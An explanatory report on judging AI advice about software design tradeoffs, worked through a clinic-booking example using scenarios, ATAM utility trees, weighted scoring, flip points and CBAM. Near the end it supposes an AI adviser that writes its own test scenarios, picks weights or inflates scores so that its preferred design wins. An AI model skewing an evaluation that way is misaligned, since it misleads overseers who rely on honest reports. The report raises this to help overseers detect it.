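# Evaluating AI Advice on Engineering Tradeoffs with No Single Correct Answer

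## Why some engineering advice cannot be marked right or wrong

A design tradeoff is a choice in which getting more of one good thing means accepting less of another. A thicker bridge deck, for example, carries heavier lorries but needs more steel. Software engineers face the same kind of choice in architecture, which means deciding what the main parts of a system are and how they communicate. A design that keeps working when any one machine fails usually needs more machines and more people who understand them.

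Engineers now ask AI systems about design tradeoffs that have no single correct answer. In this report, the *adviser* is the AI system that recommends a design, and the *overseer* is the person, team or process that must judge whether the advice is good enough to act on. The overseer has no answer key, but some advice is still plainly worse than other advice.

Most testing of AI on software avoids this difficulty by using tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, gives a coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes code on its own) a real problem report from a software project, then runs the agent's fix against hidden tests that people wrote. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) points out that this assumes the tests already encode the correct behaviour. When they do, even the size of the job matters little. The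 same paper describes how up to 64 agents rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language in 11 days. They started from 535,496 lines and produced over a million, and the result passed all of Bun's existing tests. Those tests could show that the new Bun behaved like the old one, but not whether changing languages was a good idea.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results, where progress has been rapid, and its performance on open-ended tasks. This is their reading of the field, and the first result they cite for it, that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents had written, concerns research rather than architecture. But architecture advice is also open-ended, and agents give it all the time, often without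 being asked. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecture Without Architects* that a developer who types "a todo app with auth" receives an app with its database, login system and hosting already chosen and no reasons recorded.

Konrad and colleagues had one agent build a customer-service chatbot from each of three prompts. The prompt for a chatbot that only answered from a list of common questions produced 141 lines of code in two files. Requiring replies in a fixed data format produced 472 lines in four files, and giving the chatbot tools to call produced 827 lines in six, including a small database. Some of that growth is unsurprising because the prompts had different requirements, and Konrad and colleagues call the exercise an illustration, not experimental proof. It is also unclear how much harm the unreviewed choices do. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026)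 cites one study in which Java projects showed no change in the number of "architectural smells" (signs of poor structure) after adopting agents, and another in which agents' code lost its structure faster than people's code over long tasks.

### One company, two designs

Suppose a company runs online booking for medical clinics with six engineers, one application and one database. The system handles 200 requests a second at its busiest, and the company forecasts 600 within a year. Option A keeps the single application and adds a standby copy of the database that can take over if the main one fails. Option B splits the system into services, separate programs that the engineers can change and run independently, and links them with a message queue, which holds each message until the receiving service is ready for it. An AI adviser recommends Option B.

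Each option has advantages. Under B, a fault in the part that sends reminders doesn't have to stop patients from booking, and the company can add capacity only where the load grows. A is much easier to understand and leaves much less to repair in the middle of the night.

Architects describe such differences in terms of quality attributes. The 2022 edition of the textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*, as quoted by arc42, defines a quality attribute as a measurable or testable property of a system that indicates how well the system serves its stakeholders, beyond its basic function. Availability, security and ease of change are quality attributes; taking a booking is a function. In the textbook's older text, which survives in InformIT's *Understanding Quality Attributes in Software Architecture*, a quality attribute measures the "goodness" of a product along some dimension. The 2022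 edition replaces this with "utility" along a dimension that interests a stakeholder, so the measure now depends on whose interests are considered. A system also has no fixed amount of each attribute. For example, 2003 slides from Carnegie Mellon University describe a system as more or less secure depending on the threat.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Choosing between them then doesn't require deciding how much each criterion matters. Neither A nor B dominates the other if the criteria include how easily six people can run the system and how easily the company can expand one part of it without expanding the rest, because A does better on the first and B on the second.

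A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading a response, usually can't settle the matter, because listing criteria doesn't determine how to choose between them. The same problem remains if an overseer gives the grading to an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of a model or a person. *PReMISE* (2026), a paper about rubrics for AI judges, prints a typical set of instructions. The judge receives two responses and a numbered list of criteria, and has to name the better response. The instructions add that not every criterion applies every time and that the judge should use its own judgment to "weigh the ones that matter". The clinic company's dispute is entirely about how to do that weighing.

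### Three reasons why the key is missing

People can agree on every fact about two options and still rank them differently, because they give the criteria different weights. A weight is a number for how much a criterion counts relative to the others. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a much smaller question than the clinic's, which is how to get to campus. Response A lists walking and the bus, and describes walking as free. Response B briefly recommends one way to go. Of the rubric's four pass-or-fail criteria, A passes two (naming two travel options and mentioning cost) and B passes the other two (picking a single option and staying within twelve words).

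If the first two criteria have a weight of 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 0.70 to 0.30. The rubric allows both weightings and everything in between, including equal weights of 0.25, which produce a tie. Reading the responses more closely would not help, since nobody disputes any of the eight marks. Choosing between the responses requires deciding what the person asking cares about.

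People at the clinic company also weigh the tradeoff differently without misunderstanding the system, and more is at stake. The engineer who answers the phone at night will give a lot of weight to simplicity. A sales director who has promised a large hospital group that bookings will never stop will give more weight to uptime.

Even if they agreed on the weights, the 600 requests a second would still be a forecast. Suppose, using made-up figures, that B takes six extra engineer-months now, while A takes nothing extra now but fifteen engineer-months of hurried rebuilding if the load reaches 600. If *p* is the probability that it does, A takes 15*p* extra engineer-months on average and B takes 6, so B is less work when *p* is above 6/15, or 40 per cent. That figure is a flip point, the value of a weight or fact at which the preferred option changes. Two sensible engineers with the same sales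 figures could put the chance of reaching 600 at 30 per cent and 50 per cent, in which case the first should recommend A and the second B. The load a year later will not show which of them had the better estimate, since things with a 30 per cent chance happen three times in ten.

Waiting to see how the system performs does not settle which option was better, because the company builds only one of them. Suppose that it builds B, and that a year later the system is running smoothly at 550 requests a second. That result is worth having, but it doesn't show whether A would have done as well for half the work. Medical researchers with a similar problem give different treatments to different groups of patients, but the company has only one system. It could build both designs, at great expense, but the comparison would still be imperfect because the engineers would apply what they learned from the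 first design to the second.

Separating these reasons helps because an overseer can respond to each differently. The company can ask its own people how much weight to give each goal. It can improve a forecast, or choose a design that is less affected if the forecast is wrong. To judge the option it never built, it can only reason from tests, models and the experience of other companies.

### Wicked problems, and less wicked ones

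The classic statement of this difficulty is *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Horst Rittel, a professor of design, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, both at Berkeley. They argued that social policy problems are "wicked", in the sense of tricky or malignant, not immoral. Science, in their view, had developed to deal with "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and solutions that everyone can recognise, as in chess.

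Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, and several fit the clinic company well. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, as is the case when people weigh the criteria differently. There is no immediate or ultimate test of a solution. Every wicked problem is essentially unique, and no other company has quite this team, this load and these clinics. There is also no stopping rule: nothing in the problem shows when the work is finished, so an adviser could keep proposing refinements to B indefinitely.

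The account as a whole is too strong, though, because some of the ten properties hardly apply to the clinic company. Its problem has a fairly definite formulation, with a load, a forecast and a head count. Every attempt at a wicked problem is supposed to be a "one-shot operation", with no chance to learn by trial and error, but a company that starts with A can split off a service later if the load arrives. The company can also survive being somewhat wrong, although Rittel and Webber held that a planner has no right to be wrong. They themselves allowed that "perhaps some classes of engineers" deal with tame problems.

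Even in public policy, where the idea belongs, few problems seem to have all the properties of a wicked problem. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* reports a survey of policy experts, who saw few if any policy problems as having the full set. This is evidence against using "wicked" as a yes-or-no label, although the survey recorded the experts' perceptions and did not measure the problems themselves. *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018) goes further and rejects the concept. It argues that problems are hard mainly because of political distance between the people inquiring into them, and that these people can make progress by breaking a problem into sub-questions that have partial answers. On this view, partial answers stay out of reach only when people keep the distance between them wide.

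That suits the clinic company rather well, whose engineers and managers sit in the same few rooms. They may not be able to check which design is best, but they could find out within days whether the current application can handle 600 requests a second.

### What stays checkable

So the overseer may have no grounds for marking either A or B right and the other wrong. An answer can still be unacceptable, because advice on a tradeoff contains smaller claims, many of which are either true or false.

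If the adviser says that the company's database cannot keep a standby copy, the engineers can settle the question by checking the manual. If it argues for B because a single application could never handle the forecast load, they can run a copy of the application on test machines and send it 600 requests a second. If the copy keeps up, that argument for B fails, though there may be others.

A plan must meet some conditions regardless of its other merits. Suppose the clinics' contracts forbid the company to send patient data abroad, and the adviser's plan sends it through a message queue hosted in another country. The plan fails, however fast or cheap the queue is. Overseers need to check for broken constraints separately, because the usual tests can miss them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites one study in which passing tests was a poor indicator of whether a code change respected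 the design's constraints. In another, adding structural constraints to a task, such as required layers or fixed ways of accessing data, cut the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points. Both studies concern code rather than advice, but an adviser that recommends a design also has to keep track of many conditions at once.

A dominated option is wrong however the company weighs its priorities. If the adviser proposed B with a second message queue whose messages the first could carry just as well, the company would pay for and maintain an extra queue for no gain. Plain B is better for both the night engineer and the sales director, so the company can reject the second queue without deciding whose priorities matter more.

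An overseer can find internal contradictions by reading only the advice. For example, the adviser might praise B because its services can fail independently, then two paragraphs later have every service read from and write to one shared database. All the services would stop if that database stopped, so the reason for choosing B does not hold as written, though the plan might be repairable.

Ignored context is harder to see, because each sentence of the advice may be true. If the advice would read the same for a company with sixty engineers, the adviser has not used the fact that this company has six. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems with AI-written code, describes a similar failure, in which vague prompts often led to solutions that were correct locally but structurally incomplete. The developers had to audit and enforce by hand such things as tenant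 isolation, which keeps one customer's data away from another's. A booking system that serves many clinics needs this isolation. Two systems are too few to show how common the failure is, and part of the fault lay with the prompts, since an adviser can only use context it has been given or has asked for.

People can miss a flaw even when it is checkable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers in which 51 per cent found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code from agents, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of it. Only 2 per cent said that reviewing such code was generally not a challenge. A page of architecture advice is far shorter than a large code change, so the clinic company's overseer should have less trouble with volume. Plausible errors are still hard to spot, because plain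 English does not make a false claim about what a message queue does after a crash any easier to notice.

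## Stating the context as testable scenarios

Some claims in architecture advice are too vague to check. If the adviser writes that Option B will make the clinic company's system more reliable, no manual or load test can confirm or refute this, because "reliable" could refer to database failures, lost messages or slow performance on Monday mornings. *Scenario-Based Analysis of Software Architecture*, a mid-1990s paper by Kazman, Abowd and colleagues, gives a smaller example. Suppose changing a program's screen colours only requires editing a settings file, but changing its fonts requires recompiling it. Whether the program counts as modifiable depends on which of these its owner will want to change, just as a system's security depends on the threat.

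Architects state such circumstances as scenarios, each consisting of a concrete event and the measurable response the system should give. "The system must be reliable" is not a scenario because it includes no event and nobody could show that a system had failed to meet it.

### The six parts of a scenario

*Quality Attribute Workshops (QAWs), Third Edition* (Barbacci, Ellison and colleagues, 2003), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, divides a full scenario into six parts. Its worked example is a garage door opener. While the door is closing (the environment), an object such as a bicycle (the source) gets in its way (the stimulus). The motion sensor and its control software (the artifact) stop the door (the response) within one millisecond (the response measure).

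People tend to leave out the response measure, and without it a scenario rules out very little. Barbacci and colleagues point out that any modification is possible with enough time and money, so saying that engineers "can replace" a component means little without a limit such as "in less than two person-weeks". The environment matters too, because a response that is easy at midnight may be very hard at the busiest hour.

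For the clinic company, "the system must be reliable" could become the following scenario.

| Part | What it states | Clinic-booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the event | A faulty disk |
| Stimulus | The event | The main database server stops |
| Artifact | The part of the system affected | The booking application and its database |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | Monday, 8.30 a.m., 200 requests a second |
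| Response | What should happen | Patients can book again and keep the bookings they already had |
| Response measure | How good the response must be | Booking resumes within 60 seconds, with no confirmed booking lost |

The 60-second figure is invented, and the real one would have to come from the clinics. The response omits the standby database because mentioning it would make Option A part of the test.

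Engineers can test this scenario by stopping the database on test machines under load and timing the recovery. Option A has a standby copy of the database for this event. Option B, as the adviser proposed it, has none, and splitting the application does not restore a failed database. B does better in a different scenario, where the program that sends reminders crashes and patients can still book. So the adviser's claim that B is "more reliable" holds for a crash of the reminder program but has no support for a database failure.

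People at the company might still argue about whether the database scenario belongs under reliability or availability. Barbacci and colleagues have seen heated debates like this and think the label doesn't matter as long as a scenario shows what it means.

### From one scenario to a ranked list

Each scenario covers one concern, and the company will have many. Kazman, Abowd and colleagues describe the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM), which compares competing designs against a list of scenarios. People in different roles, such as users, administrators and maintenance engineers, supply the scenarios, which are typically one sentence long. Analysts then classify each scenario as direct or indirect. If the design already supports a scenario, it is direct, and the analysts show this by tracing the event through the design's parts. An indirect scenario requires a change to the design,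 so the analysts list every component and connection that engineers would have to add or alter, and estimate the cost.

Suppose the company expects to offer video appointments, which neither option supports yet. Under A, engineers would change the booking and calendar code inside one application. Under B, they would add a service and change the messages that two existing services exchange. If switching to a new reminder provider also required changing the booking service, the two scenarios would "interact" in that service. SAAM favours the design with the fewest such interactions, because a component that has to change for unrelated reasons is probably doing too many jobs.

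The stakeholders weight the scenarios and rank the designs overall only in the last step, which Kazman, Abowd and colleagues call subjective. Until then, the method gives a separate small result for each scenario, so an overseer can check the adviser's estimate for video appointments without first deciding how much video appointments matter.

SAAM's successor is ATAM, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, a structured review that the Software Engineering Institute developed. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, sort scenarios by how far they depart from present use:

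- Use-case scenarios describe typical use, such as a remote user who requests a report at peak time and receives it within five seconds.
- Growth scenarios describe expected changes, such as doubling the size of the database tables while keeping the average retrieval time at one second.
- Exploratory scenarios describe extreme stress, such as half of the servers failing without any effect on overall availability.

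The clinic company's forecast of 600 requests a second belongs in a growth scenario. A hospital group bringing 5,000 requests a second within a month would be an exploratory scenario. A design that fails an exploratory scenario may still be the right choice, but the company learns roughly where the design's limits are.

To collect scenarios, Barbacci and colleagues bring 5 to 30 stakeholders together for a day. Each person in turn offers a scenario, for at least two rounds, and facilitators help turn vague wishes into events with measurable responses. The group then merges near-duplicates, because splitting votes between two versions of the same concern can keep both from being chosen. Each person gets votes equal to 30 per cent of the number of scenarios. In ATAM's version of the rule, each person gets six votes for 18 scenarios (5.4, rounded up) and can divide them among scenarios or put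 them all on one. The group writes out the top four or five scenarios in all six parts, or as many of those as time allows.

One ATAM review of a dispatching system collected more than thirty scenarios, and the top five received 28, 26, 23, 13 and 12 votes. The top scenario was replanning a dispatched mission within ten minutes. Reviewers usually set a cutoff and analyse only the scenarios above it. They also compare the result with the architects' ranking, and Kazman, Klein and Clements report that this often exposes concerns the architects had neglected.

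A day-long workshop is a lot for a company with six engineers. RE Magazine describes a "mini" version with 30 minutes to two hours of brainstorming and five minutes of voting with dots.

### How well people write scenarios

Any score that uses such a list depends on how good the list is, and several experiments have studied how people write one. Bengtsson's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Architecture-Level Modifiability Analysis*, reports an experiment in which groups whose members had each prepared alone wrote better scenario profiles (sets of scenarios for judging a design) than individuals or groups that met unprepared. *Design and Evaluation of Software Architecture*, a thesis that seems to describe the same experiment, adds that profiles can vary a great deal between individuals. Relying on one senior engineer to write the list is therefore risky.

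Larger groups do not always produce better profiles. In *The impact of group size on software architecture evaluation*, Babar and Kitchenham (2007) randomly assigned 165 people to 10 groups of three, 13 groups of five and 10 groups of seven. The average quality score of the profiles was 362.4 for groups of three, 534.23 for groups of five and 444.5 for groups of seven. Groups of five scored significantly higher than groups of three (p = 0.025), but groups of seven did not. Members of the groups of three nevertheless had the best opinion of their results, so satisfaction with a workshop is a poor guide to the quality of its output.

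Biffl, Babar and Winkler (2008), in *Impact of experience and team size on the quality of scenarios*, studied 24 reviewers who together identified over 100 scenarios. Adding a person to a team of three or more raised the team's coverage of the scenarios by less than 10 per cent. This gain is smaller than Babar and Kitchenham's figures suggest, although the two experiments used different measures. The method of eliciting scenarios mattered more than the reviewers' individual experience.

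Meeting to discuss scenarios may lose more of them than it adds. Winkler, Biffl and Ali Babar (2008), in *An Empirical Investigation of Scenarios Gained and Lost in Architecture Evaluation Meetings*, asked 24 students to think of changes that a web-based collaboration tool might need over three years. The students first worked alone and then met in eight teams of three. The teams reported 15 scenarios on average, while pooling three people's lists without discussion gave 22. Among the most critical scenarios, meetings added an average of 3.0 that no member had written down beforehand and lost an average of 7.0 that at least one member had.

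Half of the students also received six categories of change to think about, such as changes to the user interface. Their teams found 9.8 critical scenarios on average, compared with 5.8 for the other teams. This is weak evidence because there were only four teams on each side. Winkler and colleagues call the difference not significant in their results but significant in their conclusions.

*An empirical study of the effectiveness of software architecture evaluation meetings* (Babar, Shen and colleagues, 2019), by the same three researchers and a fourth, again found that meetings lost more scenarios than they gained. But a shorter list isn't necessarily worse. Winkler, Biffl and Seemann ran two sessions with 54 and 52 master's students for *A Controlled Experiment on Team Meeting Style in Software Architecture Evaluation* (2010). Important scenarios made up a larger share of the lists from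 real meetings than of the pooled lists, which suggests that discussion had removed some of the less important ones. Whether teams met face to face or through a software tool made no significant difference.

Winkler and his colleagues judged a scenario's importance largely by how many participants reported it, which could undervalue a danger that only one person noticed. Biffl, Babar and Winkler found very good agreement between the results of this method and expert scoring on which scenarios were critical. This is somewhat reassuring, but experts can overlook the same things as everyone else.

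For the clinic company, the results favour having about five people write scenarios alone, with some categories as prompts, then pooling the lists and meeting to merge the scenarios and vote on them. This differs from Barbacci and colleagues' workshop, where participants think of scenarios during the session.

These experiments measured lists of scenarios, not the decisions that followed. *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design* comes closer to measuring decisions. In this quasi-experiment, university students and engineers from a manufacturer analysed a tradeoff between the environmental and financial sides of a technology, with and without scenarios. Scenarios slightly improved six of the seven decision-making practices measured by a questionnaire. These scenarios were descriptions of possible futures, as planners use the term, so the result applies only loosely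 to six-part scenarios.

### Scoring advice against the list

An overseer can first check what the adviser asked. A vague request leaves most of a scenario's six parts unspecified. If the company asks only for "a reliable design", a good adviser should ask how long the clinics can tolerate an outage and how busy the system is when an outage would do the most harm. To test this, the overseer can write the full scenarios, give the adviser only the vague request, and count how many of the missing facts it asks for or states as assumptions. The count should include only facts that could change the recommendation, so that an adviser can't score well by asking many irrelevant questions.

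The overseer can then try to match each claim in the advice to a scenario. For example, "B isolates faults" matches the crash of the reminder program, but "B is more robust" can't be matched to anything until the adviser names an event. Kazman, Klein and Clements object that requirements such as "modifiable and robust" are "not refutable", and the same objection applies to advice in those terms.

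Coverage measures how much of what the stakeholders care about the advice has dealt with. Let *vᵢ* be the number of votes for scenario *i*. Let *cᵢ* be 1 if the advice covers that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Then

coverage = (*v₁c₁* + *v₂c₂* + … + *vₙcₙ*) / (*v₁* + *v₂* + … + *vₙ*)

The overseer needs a strict rule for deciding whether advice covers a scenario, since otherwise a passing mention would earn full marks. A reasonable rule would require the advice to explain what the recommended design would do in the event and estimate the result in the units of the response measure.

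Suppose eight people at the clinic company produce nine scenarios. Each person gets three votes (30% of nine, rounded up), 24 in all, and three of the scenarios receive none. The adviser writes a first draft recommending B, then a second after the overseer complains that the first is thin.

| Scenario | Votes | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main database fails at peak time | 7 | No | Yes |
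| Load grows to 600 requests a second | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| One engineer repairs a fault at night within 30 minutes | 5 | No | Yes |
| A clinic's user tries to open another clinic's records | 3 | No | No |
| The reminder program crashes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The company adds video appointments within six weeks | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The first draft covers three of the six scenarios, but it skips two of the three with the most votes, so its coverage is only (6 + 2 + 1) / 24, or 37.5 per cent. The second draft's coverage is 21/24, or 87.5 per cent.

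The second draft is still unacceptable, because it doesn't explain how B would prevent one clinic from seeing another's patient records. The scenario covering this got only three votes, perhaps because everyone took it for granted. Scenarios required by law or contract therefore belong with the constraints that the overseer checks separately.

High coverage doesn't mean the recommendation is right, either. The adviser could earn the five votes for night repairs by saying that a fault under B would take one engineer 90 minutes to fix, three times the limit. That estimate is useful to the company and should raise the score, but it counts against B. A false estimate of 20 minutes would earn the same five votes, so the overseer still has to check the estimates.

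### Scenarios that nobody wrote down

The formula has no term for an event that everyone overlooked. *Reflection on Software Architecture Practices* describes a real-time telecommunications system that handled three scenarios well separately, but its performance fell sharply when all three happened at once, a case people had initially missed. The clinic company's nine scenarios can combine in 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, too many to discuss one by one. Software testers have systematic ways of choosing which combinations to try, and the company could use them for the few events most likely to coincide, such as a database failure during a surge in bookings.

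The votes also leave out the concerns of anyone who wasn't invited. Suppose four clinic receptionists join the workshop, bringing 12 more votes and a tenth scenario, in which a clinic loses its internet connection and the staff still need the day's appointments. They give eight votes to that scenario and four to the database failure. The second draft now covers 25 of the 36 votes, so its coverage falls from 87.5 to 69 per cent even though the draft hasn't changed. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of who voted.

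The score is least trustworthy when the adviser writes the scenarios itself, which a busy company may allow because AI systems can write them quickly. An adviser that recommends B might list a reminder crash, a surge in one part of the load and a new service for video appointments. It could then reach 100 per cent coverage without mentioning the engineer who has to find a fault across several services at night. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because an adviser that overlooked night repairs when it chose B is likely to overlook them again when it writes the test.

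The remedy is to collect the scenarios before anyone sees the advice. Barbacci and colleagues hold their workshop before the architecture exists so that the architect can design for what the stakeholders need. In an evaluation, the same timing protects the score from scenarios chosen to fit the advice. The clinic company would collect the scenarios, vote on them, and save the list with its date and the voters' names before asking the adviser anything. A sales director who already wants B could still propose scenarios that favor it, but at least other people vote too.

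The adviser should still be able to raise something that isn't on the fixed list, since it may know of failures that nobody at the company has experienced. The overseer can ask the stakeholders to vote on these additions, without telling them which option each one favours, and report coverage with and without the additions.

The company also has to decide whether to show the adviser the list. Advice is likely to be better when it is based on what the stakeholders want, but high coverage from an adviser that has seen the list shows little more than that it followed instructions. If the company is choosing between two advisers, it could hold back a few scenarios and see which adviser's advice covers them anyway. It should then provide the full list before asking for the advice it will act on.

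## Ranking what matters with a utility tree

The votes on the clinic company's scenarios show which ones its people care about, but not which will be hard to satisfy. Reviewers with only an afternoon need to know both, because a scenario that any design would handle easily deserves little of their time. ATAM reviewers record both on a utility tree, which breaks "a good system" into quality attributes and then breaks those into ranked scenarios.

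### Building the tree

The root of the tree is utility, which Kazman, Klein and Clements define as the overall "goodness" of the system. The clinic company's managers might start by saying a good booking system stays up and grows with the business. That gives two quality attributes, availability and ease of change. Availability is still too broad to rank, so they split it into database failures and failures of smaller parts. They then attach a scenario to each of these as a leaf.

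Filling in the lower levels of the tree can change people's minds about what belongs at the top. In an example from Kazman, Klein and Clements, the stakeholders first named security and modifiability as the key attributes, then found that performance and availability mattered too. At the clinic company, the missing attribute might be ease of operation, which managers who never answer the phone at night could easily overlook.

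Each leaf then gets two ratings of high, medium or low, one for its importance to the system's success and one for how hard the architects expect it to be. Kazman, Klein and Clements prefer these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 because they found that stakeholders could not make finer distinctions reliably.

ATAM reviews one architecture at a time, so the tree below is for Option B. Suppose the adviser has since added a standby database to B.

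| Quality attribute | Narrower concern | Scenario | Importance | Difficulty under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Database failure | The main database stops at peak time and booking resumes within 60 seconds | High | Medium |
| Availability | Failure of a smaller part | The reminder program crashes and patients can still book | Medium | Low |
| Ease of change | Growth | Load grows to 600 requests a second and the engineers add capacity in time | High | Medium |
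| Ease of change | New functions | The company adds video appointments within six weeks | Low | Medium |
| Ease of operation | Night repairs | One engineer repairs a fault at night within 30 minutes | High | High |
| Security | Separation of clinics | A clinic's user tries to open another clinic's records and fails | High | Medium |

The reviewers should start with night repairs, the only leaf marked high twice, and leave video appointments until last. An overseer can read the adviser's recommendation in the same order. If the adviser wrote two pages on video appointments and one sentence on night repairs, it put its effort in the wrong place.

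The difficulty marks would change for Option A, where night repairs are easier and a reminder crash is harder to contain. The importance marks should stay the same, because they describe the company rather than the design. If an adviser rates night repairs as more important when discussing A than when discussing B, the overseer can identify that fault in the advice without database expertise.

The marks rank the company's concerns, but the tree doesn't record how well A or B would meet them, so it doesn't produce a score for either option. The overseer also can't score a piece of advice by adding up the marks on the leaves it deals with. "High" and "medium" give an order but no distance between them, so the total would depend on numbers that nobody at the company chose. Suppose one draft deals with two high leaves, and another with one high and two medium. If high counts as 3 and medium as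 2, the second draft scores higher, by 7 to 6. If high counts as 9 and medium as 3, the first scores higher, by 18 to 15.

### From an order to a number

To get a number, the company needs a score for each option on each criterion and a weight for each criterion. The usual formula, as in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, is a weighted sum:

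total = (*w₁* × *v₁*) + (*w₂* × *v₂*) + … + (*wₙ* × *vₙ*)

Here *vᵢ* is the option's score on criterion *i*, usually from 0 to 100, and *wᵢ* is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1.

If a tree has weights at every level, the weight of a leaf is the product of the weights along its branch. Suppose availability has a weight of 0.4, with three quarters of that assigned to database failures and one quarter to reminder crashes. The two leaves then have weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If A scores 80 for database failures and 0 for reminder crashes, its availability score is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 0 = 60. B scores 80 on both leaves, so its availability score is 80.

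The company leaves security out of the sum because it will reject any design that lets one clinic read another's records. The other three criteria have made-up scores and two possible sets of weights.

| Criterion | Option A | Option B | Night engineer's weights | Sales director's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 60 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ease of change | 40 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ease of operation | 90 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

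With the night engineer's weights, A scores 24 + 8 + 36 = 68 and B scores 32 + 16 + 12 = 60. With the sales director's weights, A scores 24 + 16 + 18 = 58 and B scores 32 + 32 + 6 = 70. The two agree on all six scores and on how much availability matters, but they choose different designs.

Only the differences between totals are meaningful, because a score of 0 stands for the worst level under consideration rather than an absence of value. The sales director can say that B leads by 12 points, but not that B is about a fifth better.

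### Finding the flip point

Somewhere between the two sets of weights, the preferred option changes. To find out where, hold availability at 0.4 and let *w* be the weight on ease of change, which leaves 0.6 − *w* for ease of operation. Then

A = 0.4 × 60 + 40*w* + 90(0.6 − *w*) = 78 − 50*w*

B = 0.4 × 80 + 80*w* + 30(0.6 − *w*) = 50 + 50*w*

The two scores are equal when 100*w* = 28, so the choice flips at a weight of 0.28 on ease of change, where both options score 64. The company should choose A below that weight and B above it.

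The flip point for ease of change depends on the weight of availability. It falls to 0.20 if that weight rises to 0.5, and rises to 0.36 if that weight drops to 0.3. An adviser that reports a flip point therefore also has to report what it held fixed.

The scores have flip points too. With the night engineer's weights, B would tie with A if B's score for ease of operation rose from 30 to 50. The company could ask whether better monitoring tools would achieve that, which is more useful than asking whether B is "too complex".

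Small changes in weights can change the winner. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, works through a case with four criteria in which one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. When the weights change from 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent to 20, 60, 10 and 10, the second option wins by 83 to 82.5. A half-point lead is too small to justify dropping the other option, and the guidance suggests that stakeholders discuss which of the two to take forward, if not both.

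### Crediting advice that the overseer would not follow

Suppose the adviser recommends B, says it assumed the sales director's weights, shows the six scores, and adds that A would win if ease of change had a weight below 0.28. The overseer thinks the right weight is 0.2 and chooses A. The advice still deserves a good mark, because the adviser told the overseer which judgement the recommendation depended on and how much that judgement would have to change to reverse it.

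Suppose another adviser recommends A without giving any weights. The overseer agrees with the recommendation but can't tell whether the adviser considered night repairs or just prefers simple designs. If the company later hires a night support team and ease of operation matters less, the overseer couldn't tell from this advice that the answer might change. Marking advisers by whether the overseer agrees with them would put the second adviser ahead of the first. The person or AI judge doing the marking would also have to supply the missing weights.

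The overseer can check separately whether the adviser stated its weights, whether the arithmetic and the flip point are correct, and whether evidence supports the scores. None of these checks requires the overseer to share the adviser's priorities.

An adviser could settle on B first and then pick weights that make B win. This does little harm when the weights are visible, because the overseer can replace them. Biased scores are more dangerous. If the adviser raised B's score for ease of operation from 30 to 55, B would win by 70 to 68 even with the night engineer's weights. The overseer should therefore spend most of the checking time on the scores and trace each one to a scenario the engineers can test.

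The second decimal place of a weight also means little, because few people could say whether ease of change deserves 0.27 or 0.29. If the overseer thinks any weight from 0.2 to 0.35 is reasonable, the flip point falls inside that range and the choice is close.

### Setting benefit against cost

So far the totals ignore what each design costs. Kazman, Asundi and Klein (2002), in *Making Architecture Design Decisions*, describe the Cost Benefit Analysis Method (CBAM), which starts from the results of an ATAM review and adds economics. The stakeholders state four levels of response for each leading scenario: the worst, the current, the desired and the best. They give each level a utility from 0 to 100 and share out 100 votes to weight the scenarios. The architects then propose changes and estimate what level each change would reach. For any one change,

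benefit = the sum, over all scenarios, of (expected utility − current utility) × weight

return = benefit / cost

Kazman, Asundi and Klein tried this on a NASA system that processes hundreds of gigabytes of satellite data a day and distributes the results to scientists. Its manager had ten proposed changes and a limited annual budget. One proposal was to let operators split large orders. The system limited 30 per cent of orders, which had a utility of 20, while limiting none had a utility of 100. The architects expected splitting to reduce the share to 15 per cent, which has a utility of 60 by interpolation. Multiplying the 40-point gain by 5 votes gave a benefit of 200, and dividing that by the cost of 400 gave a return of 0.5.

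The leading proposal was to store each order as soon as it arrived. It gained 20, 30 and 20 points on three scenarios with 15, 15 and 10 votes, so its benefit was 300 + 450 + 200 = 950. Its cost was 1,200, so its return was 0.79. Bundling small orders came second. It gained 30 points on a scenario with 10 votes but lost 5 points on another with 5 votes, because large requests would more often miss their deadlines. Its benefit was 300 − 25 = 275 and its cost was 400, so its return was 0.69.

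The ranking changed when the team considered what could go wrong. Storing orders early relied on a database interface that might need far more code than expected, and with all such risks included, its cost could reach about 7,150. Its return then ranged from 0.12 to 0.79, with a midpoint of 0.45, and it fell from first place to fourth. Bundling's return ranged from 0.56 to 0.84, and it took first place. Kazman, Asundi and Klein estimate a 23 per cent chance that early storage was the better of the two. They recommend more work on the estimates when such a probability is between 40 and 60 per cent.

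They also treat the first ranking's match with the stakeholders' intuition as validation. This is weak support because the same people supplied the votes, utilities and costs. The second ranking is better evidence for the method because it changed the answer for a reason that is easy to see.

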